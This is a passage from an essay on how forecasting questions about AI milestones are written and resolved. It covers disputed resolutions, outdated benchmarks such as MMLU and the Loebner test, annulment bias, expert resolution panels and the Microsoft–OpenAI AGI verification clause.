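One reader of the essay objected that Metaculus is already close to the rules end of the range, and that the only real change would be to let the spirit override the letter whenever the two conflict. The reader thought the occasional better verdict would not make up for the uncertainty about how questions will resolve. They had become much less comfortable with Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria of its US election market.

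Manheim replied that intent should decide between interpretations when the wording seems ambiguous, but shouldn't change the resolution when the wording is clear. This narrower position supports a clause that uses intent as a tie-breaker and rules out one that lets intent override clear wording.

The reader answered that people disagree about what is clear, citing a question that seemed unambiguous to the reader and to its author, but not to another forecaster. The reader also thought that flexible interpretation is hard to sustain beyond a small group of like-minded people. This disagreement about what is clear seems to be the main weakness of tie-breaking clauses, because someone first has to rule that there is a tie, and the side that benefits from the literal reading will deny it.

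The narrower position is also hard to reconcile with one of the essay's own examples. If the criteria name source X, and X stops updating and recommends source Y, Manheim, like Metaculus, would use Y, even though the text clearly requires X. So in practice Manheim accepts a small overriding clause for cases where a source fails.

Juan Gil, who wrote the Rethink Priorities post on specification problems, sees a trade-off between ambiguity and alignment, and thinks much depends on the arbiter. Loose wording does forecasters little harm as long as they can predict the ruling. If the spirit of the question is obvious and the arbiter is reliable, they can forecast according to that spirit.

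Annulment, the usual alternative to an arbiter, spares everyone an unpredictable ruling but gives forecasters less reason to take part in the first place.

### The case for strict text

Gil's condition often fails, and a trader who works in finance used a 2022 Manifold market to show how. Petrov Day is the anniversary of a Soviet officer's decision to treat a missile warning as a false alarm. The forum LessWrong marks it with a red button that can take down the site's front page. In the market, traders bet on how much of the day would pass before somebody used the button.

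The page went down within a couple of hours. Somebody who saw this could reasonably bet on 10% or less of the day, with the market still trading at about 20%. Then the administrators restored the page, because a bug had let an unauthorized user press the button. The organizer decided that this didn't count, and the price climbed to about 30%. (The creator later cancelled the market and everyone got their play money back.)

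The trader concluded that if the text doesn't settle the outcome, people bet on how the resolver will decide rather than on what will happen. In a loosely worded market on whether Russia would use chemical weapons, a hedge fund deciding between a probability of 5% and 10% would study how sympathetic the market's creator was to Russia. Readers may want the resolver to follow the spirit of the question, but if forecasters can't tell how the resolver will do that, readers learn less about the event from the price.

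Several people objected that detailed text fails too. Kalshi once had a contract on whether the US government would forgive student debt. Its rules carefully defined "broad-based" relief and also required a law or an executive order. The government announced the relief by another route, and many traders lost money. In the Petrov Day market, adding "for the rest of the day" would have made the text reasonably clear, but the same hasty trader would probably still have made the same losing bet.

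Others defended loose questions because they take little effort to write. If every author had to be as precise as Metaculus requires, many wouldn't ask. Traders can also ask the creator how a hypothetical case would resolve, although they don't always want to, because everyone else can read the answer. A commenter on dreev's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describes a bettor who notices an ambiguity, says nothing and bets on the side with the larger reward. If the creator rules the other way, the bettor can press for cancellation. A bettor who buys at 20 cents and can count on cancellation either gains 80 cents or gets the 20 back.

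These objections apply more strongly to long criteria than to strict ones. The student debt contract might have been both clear and aligned with the spirit of its question if the rules hadn't specified how the government had to act. But AI questions can rarely be fixed so easily, because question writers usually add conditions to exclude trivial cases, and removing those conditions would let the trivial cases count.

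### The missile that nobody would confirm

The Tradesports contract on North Korea is a good test of spirit clauses because hardly anyone disputed the facts. According to *A Predictions Markets Mess* (Fortnow, 2006), the contract would pay $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left the country's airspace by 31 July 2006. North Korea fired seven missiles on 4 July. The US Department of Defense acknowledged the launches and said the missiles landed in the Sea of Japan, but it never explicitly confirmed that any had left North Korean airspace.

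skirchner (2006), in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch*, gives the limit as 12 nautical miles from the coast, or about 14 ordinary miles. The White House had put the distance at "about 275 miles", as a magazine article quoted by Midas Oracle, a blog on prediction markets, recounts. But only the department's confirmation counted, and on 17 July the exchange announced that it would not use "third party non-verifiable confirmations". It later settled the contract at zero.

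According to a trader's letter in National Review, the last trade, some time after the launch, was at 33.5. Traders already knew that the event had happened, so this price was roughly their estimate of P(yes given event), the chance that the question would resolve correctly. The launch also brought in people who had read the rules closely. skirchner noticed more selling than one would expect if traders were only closing earlier bets.

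A tie-breaking clause would have helped only if the wording was doubtful. Peter (2006), in *Tradesports Claim Definition*, notes that the contract could have been about whether the department confirmed where the missiles went, or about what the missiles did, with the department's statements as evidence if anyone was unsure. Traders also argued about whether the department's remarks already amounted to confirmation. On both points, the intent favours resolving the contract as yes. But the exchange thought its rule was clear, and without an independent judge, a tie-breaking clause would have left the exchange to decide whether the wording was doubtful.

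An overriding clause would probably have produced a yes, but traders would have disputed it. In the discussion thread *north korean contract* (2006), a user called james argued that the contract was about whether North Korea would show clear aggression towards its neighbours. On that view, the department's silence suggested that North Korea hadn't, so zero was the right outcome. A second trader replied that the spirit of the contract was whether North Korea would test any missiles. A third pointed out that if the exchange paid out based on the spirit, everyone who had bet against the launch would complain.

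The reading by james seems strained, since the quoted rules mention airspace and not aggression. Still, the contract was short and recent, and these traders could not agree on its purpose within three weeks of the event. A resolver in 2040 will find it harder to reconstruct the spirit of an AGI question from 2020.

The effect of an amending clause would have depended on when the exchange used it. Few traders would have minded if the exchange had replaced "Department of Defense" with "any US government department or the White House" before the launch, but the same edit after 4 July would have moved money from the sellers to the buyers.

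Peter thought the best remedy was to pay both sides. The exchange would have had to pay out twice what the two sides had put in. Chris Hibbert, who also wrote about the dispute, had objected that paying both sides would encourage investors to protest many more close calls. Peter answered that traders already had plenty of reason to protest, and that the expense would push the exchange to word its contracts better. In the end the buyers got nothing, although the exchange's chief executive, John Delaney, later acknowledged "an issue with our North Korean market definition", according to Midas Oracle, whose editor had lost money.

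A commenter on Fortnow's post blamed the habit of naming one source in advance, and thought a good judge should be free to use any. That would have fixed this contract but given the exchange more discretion. Twenty years later, Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) still used the case as its example of how a specific definition can go wrong. Its preferred alternative is a market on when somebody will factor the RSA numbers, large published numbers used to test code-breaking methods. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, so the letter and the spirit of the question hardly differ, which is true of few AI milestones.

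### An AI that can write an AI

The Metaculus question "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?" has the opposite problem, because its text may be too easy to satisfy. It resolves on the date when an AI system exists that could, if it chose to, comply with a request to build a general-purpose programming system. That programming system must itself be able to produce, "from scratch", a deep-learning program for transcribing speech.

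Some forecasters think AI can already do this, and a critic of the question explained how. Transcribed speech recordings are freely available, and a training script for a standard type of network takes fewer than 100 lines. Any modern coding model can write such a script, so the bottom layer is easy. For the middle layer, the AI can train a coding model the same way, using public data and a known design. That takes an enormous amount of computing power, but whether anyone would pay for it doesn't matter, because the question is only whether an AI could comply.

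The background section suggests a more ambitious intent. It argues that an AI able to design a system that designs other systems could presumably also design upgrades to itself, which could lead to rapid self-improvement. A forecaster who has read this may take "from scratch" to mean that the AI has to invent a new type of network instead of copying one. But the critic pointed out that building something to a known specification doesn't show that an AI can design something better. The criteria don't require the new system to be better than the old one.

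Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed the question as still open in 2025, with 627 forecasters and a median forecast of 24 April 2028. If most of them had accepted the literal argument, the median would presumably have been much earlier. Most were probably forecasting something harder, or expected the administrators to require it.

A tie-breaking clause works fairly well here. "From scratch" has at least two reasonable meanings, and the background favours the one that requires a new design. The resolver would still have to decide how different the design must be to count as new, since a model can easily produce a random design that nobody has used simply because it is bad.

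A clause letting the spirit of the question override its letter would take the resolver much further from the written criteria. If that spirit is self-improvement, speech transcription hardly matters, and the resolver has to decide when an AI could first design a better version of itself. The question provides no test for that. Its background describes a worry but doesn't specify what would confirm it, so the background isn't much use as a criterion.

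The author could instead amend the text, for example by requiring the new system to transcribe speech more accurately than any system available when the question opened. That would be a better question, but hundreds of people have already forecast the old one. Those who read the text literally and so gave early dates would score worse after the change, even though they made no mistake.

| Rule | Missile contract | Speech-transcription question |
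|---|---|---|
| Text alone | No, as the exchange read it | When an AI could first have the standard program written |
| Tie-breaking clause | Yes, if the exchange admits a doubt | When an AI could first have a new design written |
| Overriding clause | Yes, on most views of the spirit | When an AI could improve on itself, with no stated test |
| Amending clause | Yes, if the exchange widens the source rule | A later date, unfair to people who have already forecast |

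Annulment would avoid the choice. In June 2024 Metaculus annulled a question by LordNPython (2023) on when the public would have free access to an AI that can write working programs at least 50,000 lines long. The question had been open for a year and was not due to close until 2050. Its 38 forecasters got no score. Annulling the speech-transcription question would discard the forecasts of more than 600 people.

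### Who bears the cost

Strict text is best for forecasters who read it carefully. It hurts forecasters who trusted the headline, and it gives the people who asked the question a reliable answer to a slightly different one. A clause that lets the spirit of the question override the text makes the askers more likely to get the answer they wanted, but forecasters then have to predict somebody's idea of that spirit. Amendments mainly hurt people who forecast early, whom a long-range question needs most.

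Under any of these rules, later readers are worse off if nobody recorded the question's intent. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found five AI questions that the community had thought at least 75% likely to have resolved by then. Only two had. One of the other three perhaps should have resolved too, according to its comments. Counting it would raise the share from 40% to 60%, so a single disputed reading changes how overconfident the forecasters look. The analyst was reluctant to put much weight on the result, partly for this reason.

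People who score old surveys have the same difficulty. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* reported that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts counted two milestones, sorting very large lists and writing good Python code, as not achieved. The survey had required a certain type of neural network to do them in a certain way, but AI came to do them differently. This verdict is right if the survey was meant to measure progress in one kind of network, but too strict if it was meant to measure ability. The same commenter planned to mark human-level speech transcription as not achieved, while Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates it to 2022 and calls this kind of grading "hard and subjective".

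The balance between the clauses depends on how far ahead a question looks. Let *d* be the chance that the letter and the spirit give different answers. A resolver who always follows the text gets the intended answer wrong with probability *d*. A resolver with an overriding clause can fail in two ways, by missing a real difference (with probability *a*) or by departing from text that was fine (with probability *b*):

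P(wrong answer) = d × a + (1 − d) × b

Suppose a clause lets the spirit of a question override its text, and that resolving under this clause gives the wrong answer in 15% of cases where the text is wrong and 3% of cases where the text is right. If the text of a three-month question has a 2% chance of giving the wrong answer, the clause raises that chance to 3.2%. If the text of a twenty-year AI question has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer, the clause lowers it to 5.4%. The clause reduces errors when the text's chance of giving the wrong answer is above about 3.4%.

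Money raises *b*, because people with a large stake will work hard to persuade the resolver that the spirit of the question favors them. If *b* rises to 0.12, *d* must exceed about 12% for the overriding clause to be worth having. A long horizon may also raise *b*, since the author may be gone and the resolver may never have met anyone who remembers the question's purpose. A dated paragraph on what the author wanted to find out takes almost no effort to write and should lower both *a* and *b*.

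People who vote on disputed Polymarket bets can also have money on them. According to *Strange Judges* (2026), traders had disputed more than 1,150 bets so far in 2026, more than in all of 2025. One voter, known as Scout, acknowledged routinely betting on disputes while voting on them, and argued that voters with no stake spend at most five minutes on research. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to give voters who have a stake an overriding clause.

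Even when the text is applied strictly, traders with money at stake look for loopholes. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes how platforms settled markets on the same Super Bowl appearance by the rapper Cardi B differently because they interpreted a key term differently. For real-money markets, the safest combination seems to be a tie-breaking clause with an independent judge and a rule that allows amendments only before much money has come in. A long-range AI question with only reputation at stake can give the resolver more discretion. It could let the resolver override the text in a few listed cases, such as when a source refuses to comment or a result uses a method the question was meant to exclude.

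Small private bets can do without most of this. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether an AI will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. A commenter on *AGI When?* expects that nobody will ever train an AI to deceive the judges well enough, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. But the commenter also thinks either man might concede, for instance if Kapor decided that AI was clever enough to pass but too honest to try. A market with a thousand traders can't be settled by concession, because the losing traders never all agree that they have lost.

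## When the criteria go out of date

A question can work well when it opens and stop working before anybody resolves it. This is especially likely with AI questions, because their criteria often name a contest, an exam or a benchmark, and few of these stay useful for as long as the question is open. The organizers may close the test, it may become easy for AI systems, or its answers may leak into training data. Researchers may also discover that the test was always faulty, or nobody may bother to run it. Between them, the two Metaculus AGI questions from 2020 have had all of these problems.

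### What became of the tests

The "weakly general AI" question requires a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The contest last ran in 2019, and by then the public rated the chatbots, with no panel of judges or human competitors. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* still opened in September 2021. Five people forecast the date, with a median of July 2031, and the question resolved as ambiguous. The facts seem clear, so "annulled" would be the better label under Metaculus' current definitions.

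The AGI question can still be resolved even though the contest has ended, because it asks for a type of test, which anyone can hold. But the resolver has to work out what that type was. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs it from archived pages that go up to 2018. There were four judges, four programs and four humans, and in each of four rounds a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes. A program won silver if it fooled half the judges. According to the post, even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance. If all four judges could only guess, it would fool at least two of them with probability 11/16, or 69%. "Reliably" passing therefore can't mean winning every time, and the criteria don't specify how often a program has to win.

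At least two other Metaculus questions use the same "silver" standard. One is about how many years will pass between a silver Turing test and AGI. Another, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60% in late 2024, when it was closed and awaiting resolution. One ruling on the format of a defunct contest could affect all three.

Winograd schemas, the sentences with a tricky pronoun, were almost solved before the AGI question opened. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that no system did much better than chance in a 2016 competition. In May 2019 a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and that November another reached 90.1%. Two months later, Metaculus set its bar at 90%, though the November result didn't necessarily count because the criteria ask for a "robust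 version" of the test.

"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", written partly by people who had helped create the challenge, concludes that solving the schemas is no substitute for common sense. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, had warned one of them in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow task. Davis wrote 60 schemas that remain unpublished. Keeping questions secret protects against leaks, but writing good ones is slow (Davis managed about three an hour), and small sets give noisy scores. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would score below 90% on a set of 60 about four times in ten.

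For the SAT, the criteria specify an exam from about 2015 to 2020. That was prudent, because the College Board has since replaced the paper exam with a shorter digital one that adapts to each student's answers. But exams of that age have had years to spread across the internet, and the criteria allow fewer than ten of them in the training data. Developers rarely publish a full list of what they trained on, so a resolver can't check. Asking for the newest exam would make leaks into the training data less likely, but the College Board could then unintentionally change the difficulty of the test.

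The "general AI" question uses MMLU, a 57-subject test whose answer key is partly wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the test's questions contain errors, based on 14 experts' review of 100 questions from each subject. A system marked wrong on every faulty question would need to score about 96% on the others to average 90%.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. At least 30 had the wrong answer recorded, so a virologist who answered every question correctly would score at most about 70%. Ten leading models of the time scored 55% to 60% on virology as a whole, but 86% to 93% on the questions without faults. In law and formal logic, some models did as well or better on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues think these models may have memorized the answer key. On a faulty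 test, having seen the answer key can therefore raise a model's score more than knowing the subject does.

The main problem with the Montezuma's Revenge criterion is that few people still work on the game. The limit of 100 hours of play also means less than it did, because the criteria don't stop a developer from first training a system on very similar games, and a language model has probably read walkthroughs of this one.

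### The missing 75% rule

Copies of the "general AI" question have different MMLU requirements. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every task and an average of 90%. The text saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* on 15 March 2026 requires only the average. Manifold's market is supposed to mirror the question, so its creator had no reason to add a rule. Metaculus therefore almost certainly dropped the 75% requirement while people were forecasting.

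This may not have been the first change. The question opened on 23 August 2020, but Hendrycks and colleagues didn't post their MMLU paper until September, and the robotics item specifies a "circa-2021" model car. Unless the recorded opening date is wrong, some of the forecasts were made before the tests that will be used to resolve them existed.

Dropping the rule was probably an improvement. If the virology errors are typical of the full set, a system could have reached 75% in that subject only by repeating some of the mistakes in the answer key. But the edit also made the criteria easier to meet, so a forecaster who had entered a late date because of the virology problem is now worse off than one who hadn't read the criteria closely.

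Manifold's market still has the old text, along with a promise to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus. A system that averages 92% on MMLU but scores 60% in virology would meet the current Metaculus requirement and fail the one on Manifold's page. Manifold's resolver would then have to decide whether to follow the promise or the old text.

### Fallback rules in order

Metaculus advises writers to ask what happens if a source stops publishing, and to plan for surprises they can't name. For an AI test, a writer can list several fallback rules and tell the resolver to use the first one that works. It makes sense to start with the rule that needs the least judgement:

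1. *A named successor.* The criteria specify which test or publication replaces the original.
2. *A sufficiently similar test.* The resolver may accept another test that meets stated conditions.
3. *The best available estimate.* The resolver works out the likely result from incomplete or indirect evidence.
4. *Expert judgement.* Experts decide whether a system would have passed if somebody had run the test.
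5. *Annulment.* This is the last resort.

A successor test is easy to apply but may be easier or harder than the original, as with the two versions of METR's time-horizon test. The corrected MMLU is an extreme case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 60% on the original virology questions and 91% on the sound ones, so switching tests would turn a failure at a 75% threshold into a pass. A writer who names a successor in advance should therefore also say whether the threshold will change too.

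"Sufficiently similar" needs conditions too, because people tend to pick substitutes that suit the system they have in mind. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that an early version of Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, already satisfied the Montezuma's Revenge requirement "per its original intention". The evidence is Operator's performance in a simple platform game, which the paper's author created with an AI model and adapted to Operator's poor vision. Operator kept failing to climb a ladder until the author explained that it was moving up and should keep pressing the button, and then it finished the game.

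That is some evidence that Operator could take advice and correct its mistakes. But it is far too easy a substitute for exploring 24 rooms from the screen image, and it removes the part of the test that Operator was worst at. A better clause would list what any substitute must keep: an unfamiliar game, the screen as the only input, no help from a person, and a limit on playing time.

An estimate works best when most of the evidence exists. Suppose a developer publishes scores for 50 of the 57 MMLU subjects, averaging 94%, and nobody can test the model again. The model's overall average reaches 90% if it averaged at least about 61% on the other seven, and a resolver can be fairly confident that it did. An estimate based on a different test, taken by a different version of the model, would be close to a guess.

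The writer also has to say when each rule takes over. A closed contest is easy to recognize, and a clause could treat it as closed if nobody has held it for two years. But a leaked or faulty test still produces scores, so a fallback rule that applies only when a source "no longer exists" would leave the resolver with a published 93% that shows very little. For these cases the trigger has to be evidence about the test, such as a published audit that finds errors in more than 5% of its questions, a standard MMLU would already have failed.

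### A mathematics exam with three ways to yes

One AI forecasting question from around 2020 had several of these rules built in. Its short form asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. The full criteria offered three routes to a yes:

- a credible report that a neural model scored at least 70% on the set of tasks in a 2019 DeepMind paper;
- a judgement by a council of experts that such a model was 95% likely to be possible, if a competent enough lab tried to build it;
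- a neural model whose result on another benchmark the council considered equally impressive, with 95% confidence.

The first clause is an ordinary test with a fixed version and score. It would fail if nobody ran a good model on the test.

The second clause deals with that failure through a counterfactual criterion, but "competent enough" doesn't specify how much money and time the imaginary lab has. The deadline is also a small problem because, read literally, it required the council to reach its judgement by 2021. The council would do better to meet a few months later and judge what had been possible by the deadline.

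The third clause helps if researchers move on to a different test. Its weak point is the word "impressive", because a result that would have amazed a council in 2019 might look routine two years later. The choice of benchmark can also mislead the council. Suppose a model's real ability is equivalent to 65% on the original tasks, and its results on ten comparable benchmarks scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its best result will be about 71% on average, and someone who shows the council only that result can make the model look good enough. The question's writers rated their question as highly robust, but they warned about this kind of failure and had no good general solution for it.

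The 95% standard makes a yes hard to get. If the council thinks there is an 80% chance that a lab could have built the model, and neither of the other clauses applies, the question resolves no. If a well-calibrated council gave 80% in each of 100 such cases, labs could have built about 80 of the models, but all 100 questions would resolve no.

Whether that is too strict depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *A* be the harm of a wrong yes, *B* the harm of a wrong no, and *p* the council's probability that the model was possible. Resolving yes does less expected harm when

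p > A ÷ (A + B)

A threshold of 95% is right if a wrong yes is 19 times as harmful as a wrong no. That could make sense for a question on whether an AI has tried to seize power, where a false alarm might discredit later warnings. Such a high threshold seems hard to justify for a mathematics exam. A threshold of 70% or 80% would still guard against an overexcited council, and fewer real successes would be counted as failures.

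### How annulment can bias a record

Even though nobody wins or loses when a question is annulled, annulling can distort the record if the resolver is more likely to do it when one particular answer is true.

Suppose a platform has 100 AI questions, and the event happens in 60 of them. The source disappears in half of those 60 cases and in a tenth of the other 40, and the platform annuls every question that has lost its source.

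| | Event happened | Event didn't happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Annulled | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Scored | 30 | 36 | 66 |

Of the scored questions, 30 resolved yes and 36 resolved no, so the event seems to have happened 45% of the time instead of 60%. A forecaster who entered 60% for every question matched the true rate exactly, but gets an average Brier score of 0.269 on the scored questions, against 0.248 for someone who entered 45%. An analyst who sees only the scores will conclude that the first forecaster expected too much from AI.

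Sources may well disappear more often after a success. Once AI can easily pass a test, the test's maintainers have less reason to keep it running and developers have less reason to report their scores. The opposite bias could also arise, for example if resolvers annul old questions about failed projects that no longer get news coverage.

If the source disappeared in a third of the cases on both sides, the scored questions would still show 60% yes. In an essay against cancelling markets, dreev likewise argues that cancellation is fair only if it was equally likely however the question turned out. A commenter on the essay recalls a market on the 2024 US presidential election where nobody could add Kamala Harris as an option after Joe Biden withdrew. The moderators decided to cancel the market only if Harris won, so bets that she would lose could pay out but bets that she would win could not.

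Analyses of AI forecasts have to work with this kind of record. Open Philanthropy published one that covered 111 Metaculus questions about AI, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The other 42 had either not resolved yet or ended without a clear answer. The analysis cites an earlier study of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Annulling successes more often than failures would create that impression even if the forecasters had no bias, though this doesn't show that it happened here.

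Analysts can at least work out how much the missing questions might matter. In the example, the true share of yes answers must lie between 30%, if none of the 34 annulled events happened, and 64%, if all of them did. Resolvers could narrow the range by recording with each annulment whether they think the event probably happened. This wouldn't change anyone's score, but a later analyst could use it to estimate the share at close to 60%.

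### Changing a question after people have forecast

When a flaw appears in an open question, its administrators have options besides waiting and then annulling it. The least disruptive is to edit the text without changing its meaning, which doesn't make existing forecasts any worse. For example, the "general AI" question now links to a web archive's January 2025 copy of the assembly instructions for the model Ferrari, so the criterion will still be usable if the publisher takes its own page down.

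Other edits change what people are forecasting. Earlier forecasts stay on the question, and anyone who doesn't come back will be scored on criteria they never saw. Metaculus usually notes such changes in the question and in its comments, but this only helps people who return to the site.

Dated notes show which version of a question each person forecast on. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* has a list of them. On 25 July 2024, "by 2025" in its title became "by the end of 2025". Someone who read only the old title might have thought that the 2025 Olympiad didn't count. An earlier note had already listed 2025 as a qualifying year, so the edit made the title match the criteria. If an edit changes the criteria themselves, the administrators could score older forecasts by the old text and newer ones by the new text, but they would then have to resolve the question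 twice.

Opening a new version of a question avoids the old one's faults without changing the wording people have already forecast on, but most forecasters may not move to the new version. More than three years after Matthew Barnett's Turing test question opened, it had only about a tenth as many forecasters as the older "general AI" question. People keep quoting the question with more forecasters, and its administrators still have to resolve or annul it eventually. Linking the old question to the new one and inviting everyone who has forecast on the old one would probably help.

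The last option is to resolve a yes-or-no question to a percentage. dreev recommends this when an event has partly or arguably happened. For example, a creator might decide that it "counts as 75% YES". On a market, a yes contract then pays 75 cents. Someone who bought it at 20 cents makes 55 cents, compared with 80 cents after a full yes and nothing after a cancellation. Traders who sold earlier at a profit keep their gains, whereas Manifold takes such gains back when it cancels a market.

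Scoring a forecast against a percentage is simple, but it can flatter the forecaster. If a question resolves to 75%, a forecast of 60% has a Brier score of

(0.60 − 0.75)² = 0.0225

If the event really had a 75% chance of counting as yes and the resolver had to choose, the expected score would be

0.75 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.21

The difference of 0.1875 is the same for every forecast on the question, so the ranking of forecasters doesn't change. But a forecaster who answers many questions that resolve to percentages will look much better than one who answers ordinary questions. A platform should average the two kinds separately when it compares forecasters.

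A question can also resolve to a percentage instead of holding expert judgement to a strict threshold. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* does this if no AI beats the community and no negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025. The market then resolves to its creator's probability that an existing AI, given four months of one engineer's time, could have beaten the community's average Brier score on all of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions. If the creator thought this 80% likely, the market would resolve to 80%, while the council in the mathematics question would have had to answer no.

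This rule specifies most of what the mathematics question left open, including the budget and the measure of success. The creator also promised not to trade. The rule still makes everyone forecast one person's opinion, and one careful person might honestly say 50% where another would say 80%. Using the market's own price would avoid that, but dreev points out that a rich enough trader could push the price down to 1% and then collect on it.

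All of this is hard to apply to the two AGI questions, because they ask for a date. If experts were 75% sure that a system could have passed the Loebner-style test by June 2026, Metaculus couldn't enter 75% as the answer. It would have to choose a day, perhaps the first on which the experts thought a pass more likely than not. It would also have to tell forecasters the rule for choosing that day long before anyone knew the result.

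## What to tell a panel

Sometimes only experts can settle a question, for example because nobody ran the test named in its criteria. Those experts then need *panel instructions*, a written brief on what to decide, what evidence to use, what standard to apply and how to vote. Without one, they can agree on every fact and still disagree about what they are voting on. The published instructions for AI milestones are short and leave a lot out.

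### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 a project called Parallel Forecast announced the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who would settle questions for any forecasting platform that asked. The organizers wanted at least five members from different organizations and research fields. They had four kinds of question in mind:

- *Counterfactual questions* use the counterfactual criterion, as in the Othello example, where the judges decide whether somebody could have built the program.
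- *Similarity questions* compare results on different tests. If developers train an agent on a new version of Dota 2, somebody has to decide how it compares with the program that OpenAI built for the old one.
- *Definition-of-terms questions* are about whether a case fits a term. One example is how many extra rewards designers can add to guide a system's training before it no longer learns "from first principles".
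- *Valuation questions* ask for an opinion, such as how plausible a research plan for safe AI will seem to a particular evaluator in three years.

A brief written for one kind of question won't work for another. For a counterfactual question, the brief needs to specify the imaginary developer's budget. For a similarity question, it needs to specify what to compare, since an agent could win more games than the older program but need ten times the practice. For a valuation question, a standard of proof is almost meaningless, because the judges' opinion is itself the outcome. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* suggests a valuation question on how Open Philanthropy will evaluate its own AI safety grants. Such questions are closer to real decisions but, according to the essay, may be worse as forecasting questions.

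The council was to meet about once a quarter. For each batch of questions, members would spend an hour on a first look and two hours deciding the resolutions, using reading material the organizers had prepared. If the first look came before a question opened, members could point out a vague term while the question's author could still fix it without hurting any forecaster. This early feedback seems at least as valuable as the verdicts.

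The organizers would settle yes-or-no questions by majority vote, which they called the only fair rule for a binary outcome. The mathematician Kenneth May proved roughly this in 1952, but his theorem assumes that yes and no deserve equal treatment. The organizers' Othello question deliberately treated them unequally by requiring more than 95% confidence for a yes. Both rules can apply if each judge uses the 95% standard and the panel then counts votes, though the organizers didn't state this explicitly.

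It is unclear whether the council ever ruled on anything. The organizers launched it in beta and linked to a database for its verdicts, but no platform is known to have used one to settle a question.

### Two committees on paper

The list of AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023 revived the idea. Many of its questions resolve to the best estimate of a "resolution council". One is about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't publish the figure, so the council is left to make the judgement calls.

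A majority vote can't produce a best estimate. Suppose three judges put the spending at $50 billion, $80 billion and $500 billion. The median is $80 billion and the mean is $210 billion, so a forecaster who said $80 billion is exactly right if the panel's answer is the median and far too low if it is the mean. The question has no rule for choosing between them.

The list also considers asking the council how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from a very large training run, but says this would rather defeat the point, because the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. The same concern applies to panels in general. A panel helps when its members will have evidence that forecasters lack today. Otherwise, forecasters are only predicting another group's guess.

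The Metaculus "general AI" question has a committee clause. In Manifold's copy, a "special committee" of the question's author and two AI experts, whom the author chooses "in good faith", can resolve the question by majority vote. The clause doesn't specify who can convene the committee, how sure its members must be, or what happens if the author has lost interest or died. Both are ordinary risks for a question that opened in 2020 and may run past 2036.

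The committee can also only end the question by voting yes. Because the question asks for a date, a no leaves it open, and the committee could presumably vote again on the next model. If each vote on an inadequate system had an independent 10% chance of a mistaken yes, the chance of at least one mistake in five votes would be

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The same three people would tend to repeat their judgements, so the real figure should be lower. Still, the instructions for an open-ended question should limit how often the panel can meet, or require new evidence for each meeting.

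This clause is hard to reconcile with Metaculus' rule that only its administrators can resolve questions. The guidelines list no exception to that rule, although a few questions, including this one, name their own judges. If the committee voted yes and the administrators disagreed, the committee's decision would stand under the clause but not under the guidelines. Keeping the authority with staff ensures that somebody can resolve the question for as long as the platform exists, but staff who aim to spend 15 minutes on a question can't do a panel's work. A workable compromise is for the panel to give a verdict and for an administrator to check only that the panel followed its instructions.

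### The panel that was to verify AGI

Far more depended on a panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in October 2025. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 in return for access to its technology, and the arrival of AGI was supposed to end much of that access. The original contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

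That is almost the wording of OpenAI's charter, and it is just as hard to apply. A later agreement reportedly used a financial test instead. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a news report that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the test required only the ability, a system could have met it before earning any money, and somebody would have had to judge whether it had.

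At first, OpenAI could trigger the clause alone, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified*. This put Microsoft in an uncomfortable position. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that, under the new agreement, an "independent expert panel" would verify any AGI declaration the company made.

The announcement contains no standard of proof, no voting rule and no list of members. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* complained that the companies had not even said what AGI meant, and TechRadar asked who would choose the judges. (TechRadar also wrote that AGI would now have to think across domains and learn independently, but the announcement sets no such test.)

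Even "verify" is ambiguous. The panel could have decided for itself whether the system was AGI, or only whether OpenAI's declaration was reasonable. Judges who thought there was a 40% chance that the system was AGI might reject the declaration under the first reading and accept it under the second, much as an appeal court can uphold a decision it would not have made.

The companies also tied different consequences to different events:

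| What would end | When, according to the announcement |
|---|---|
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
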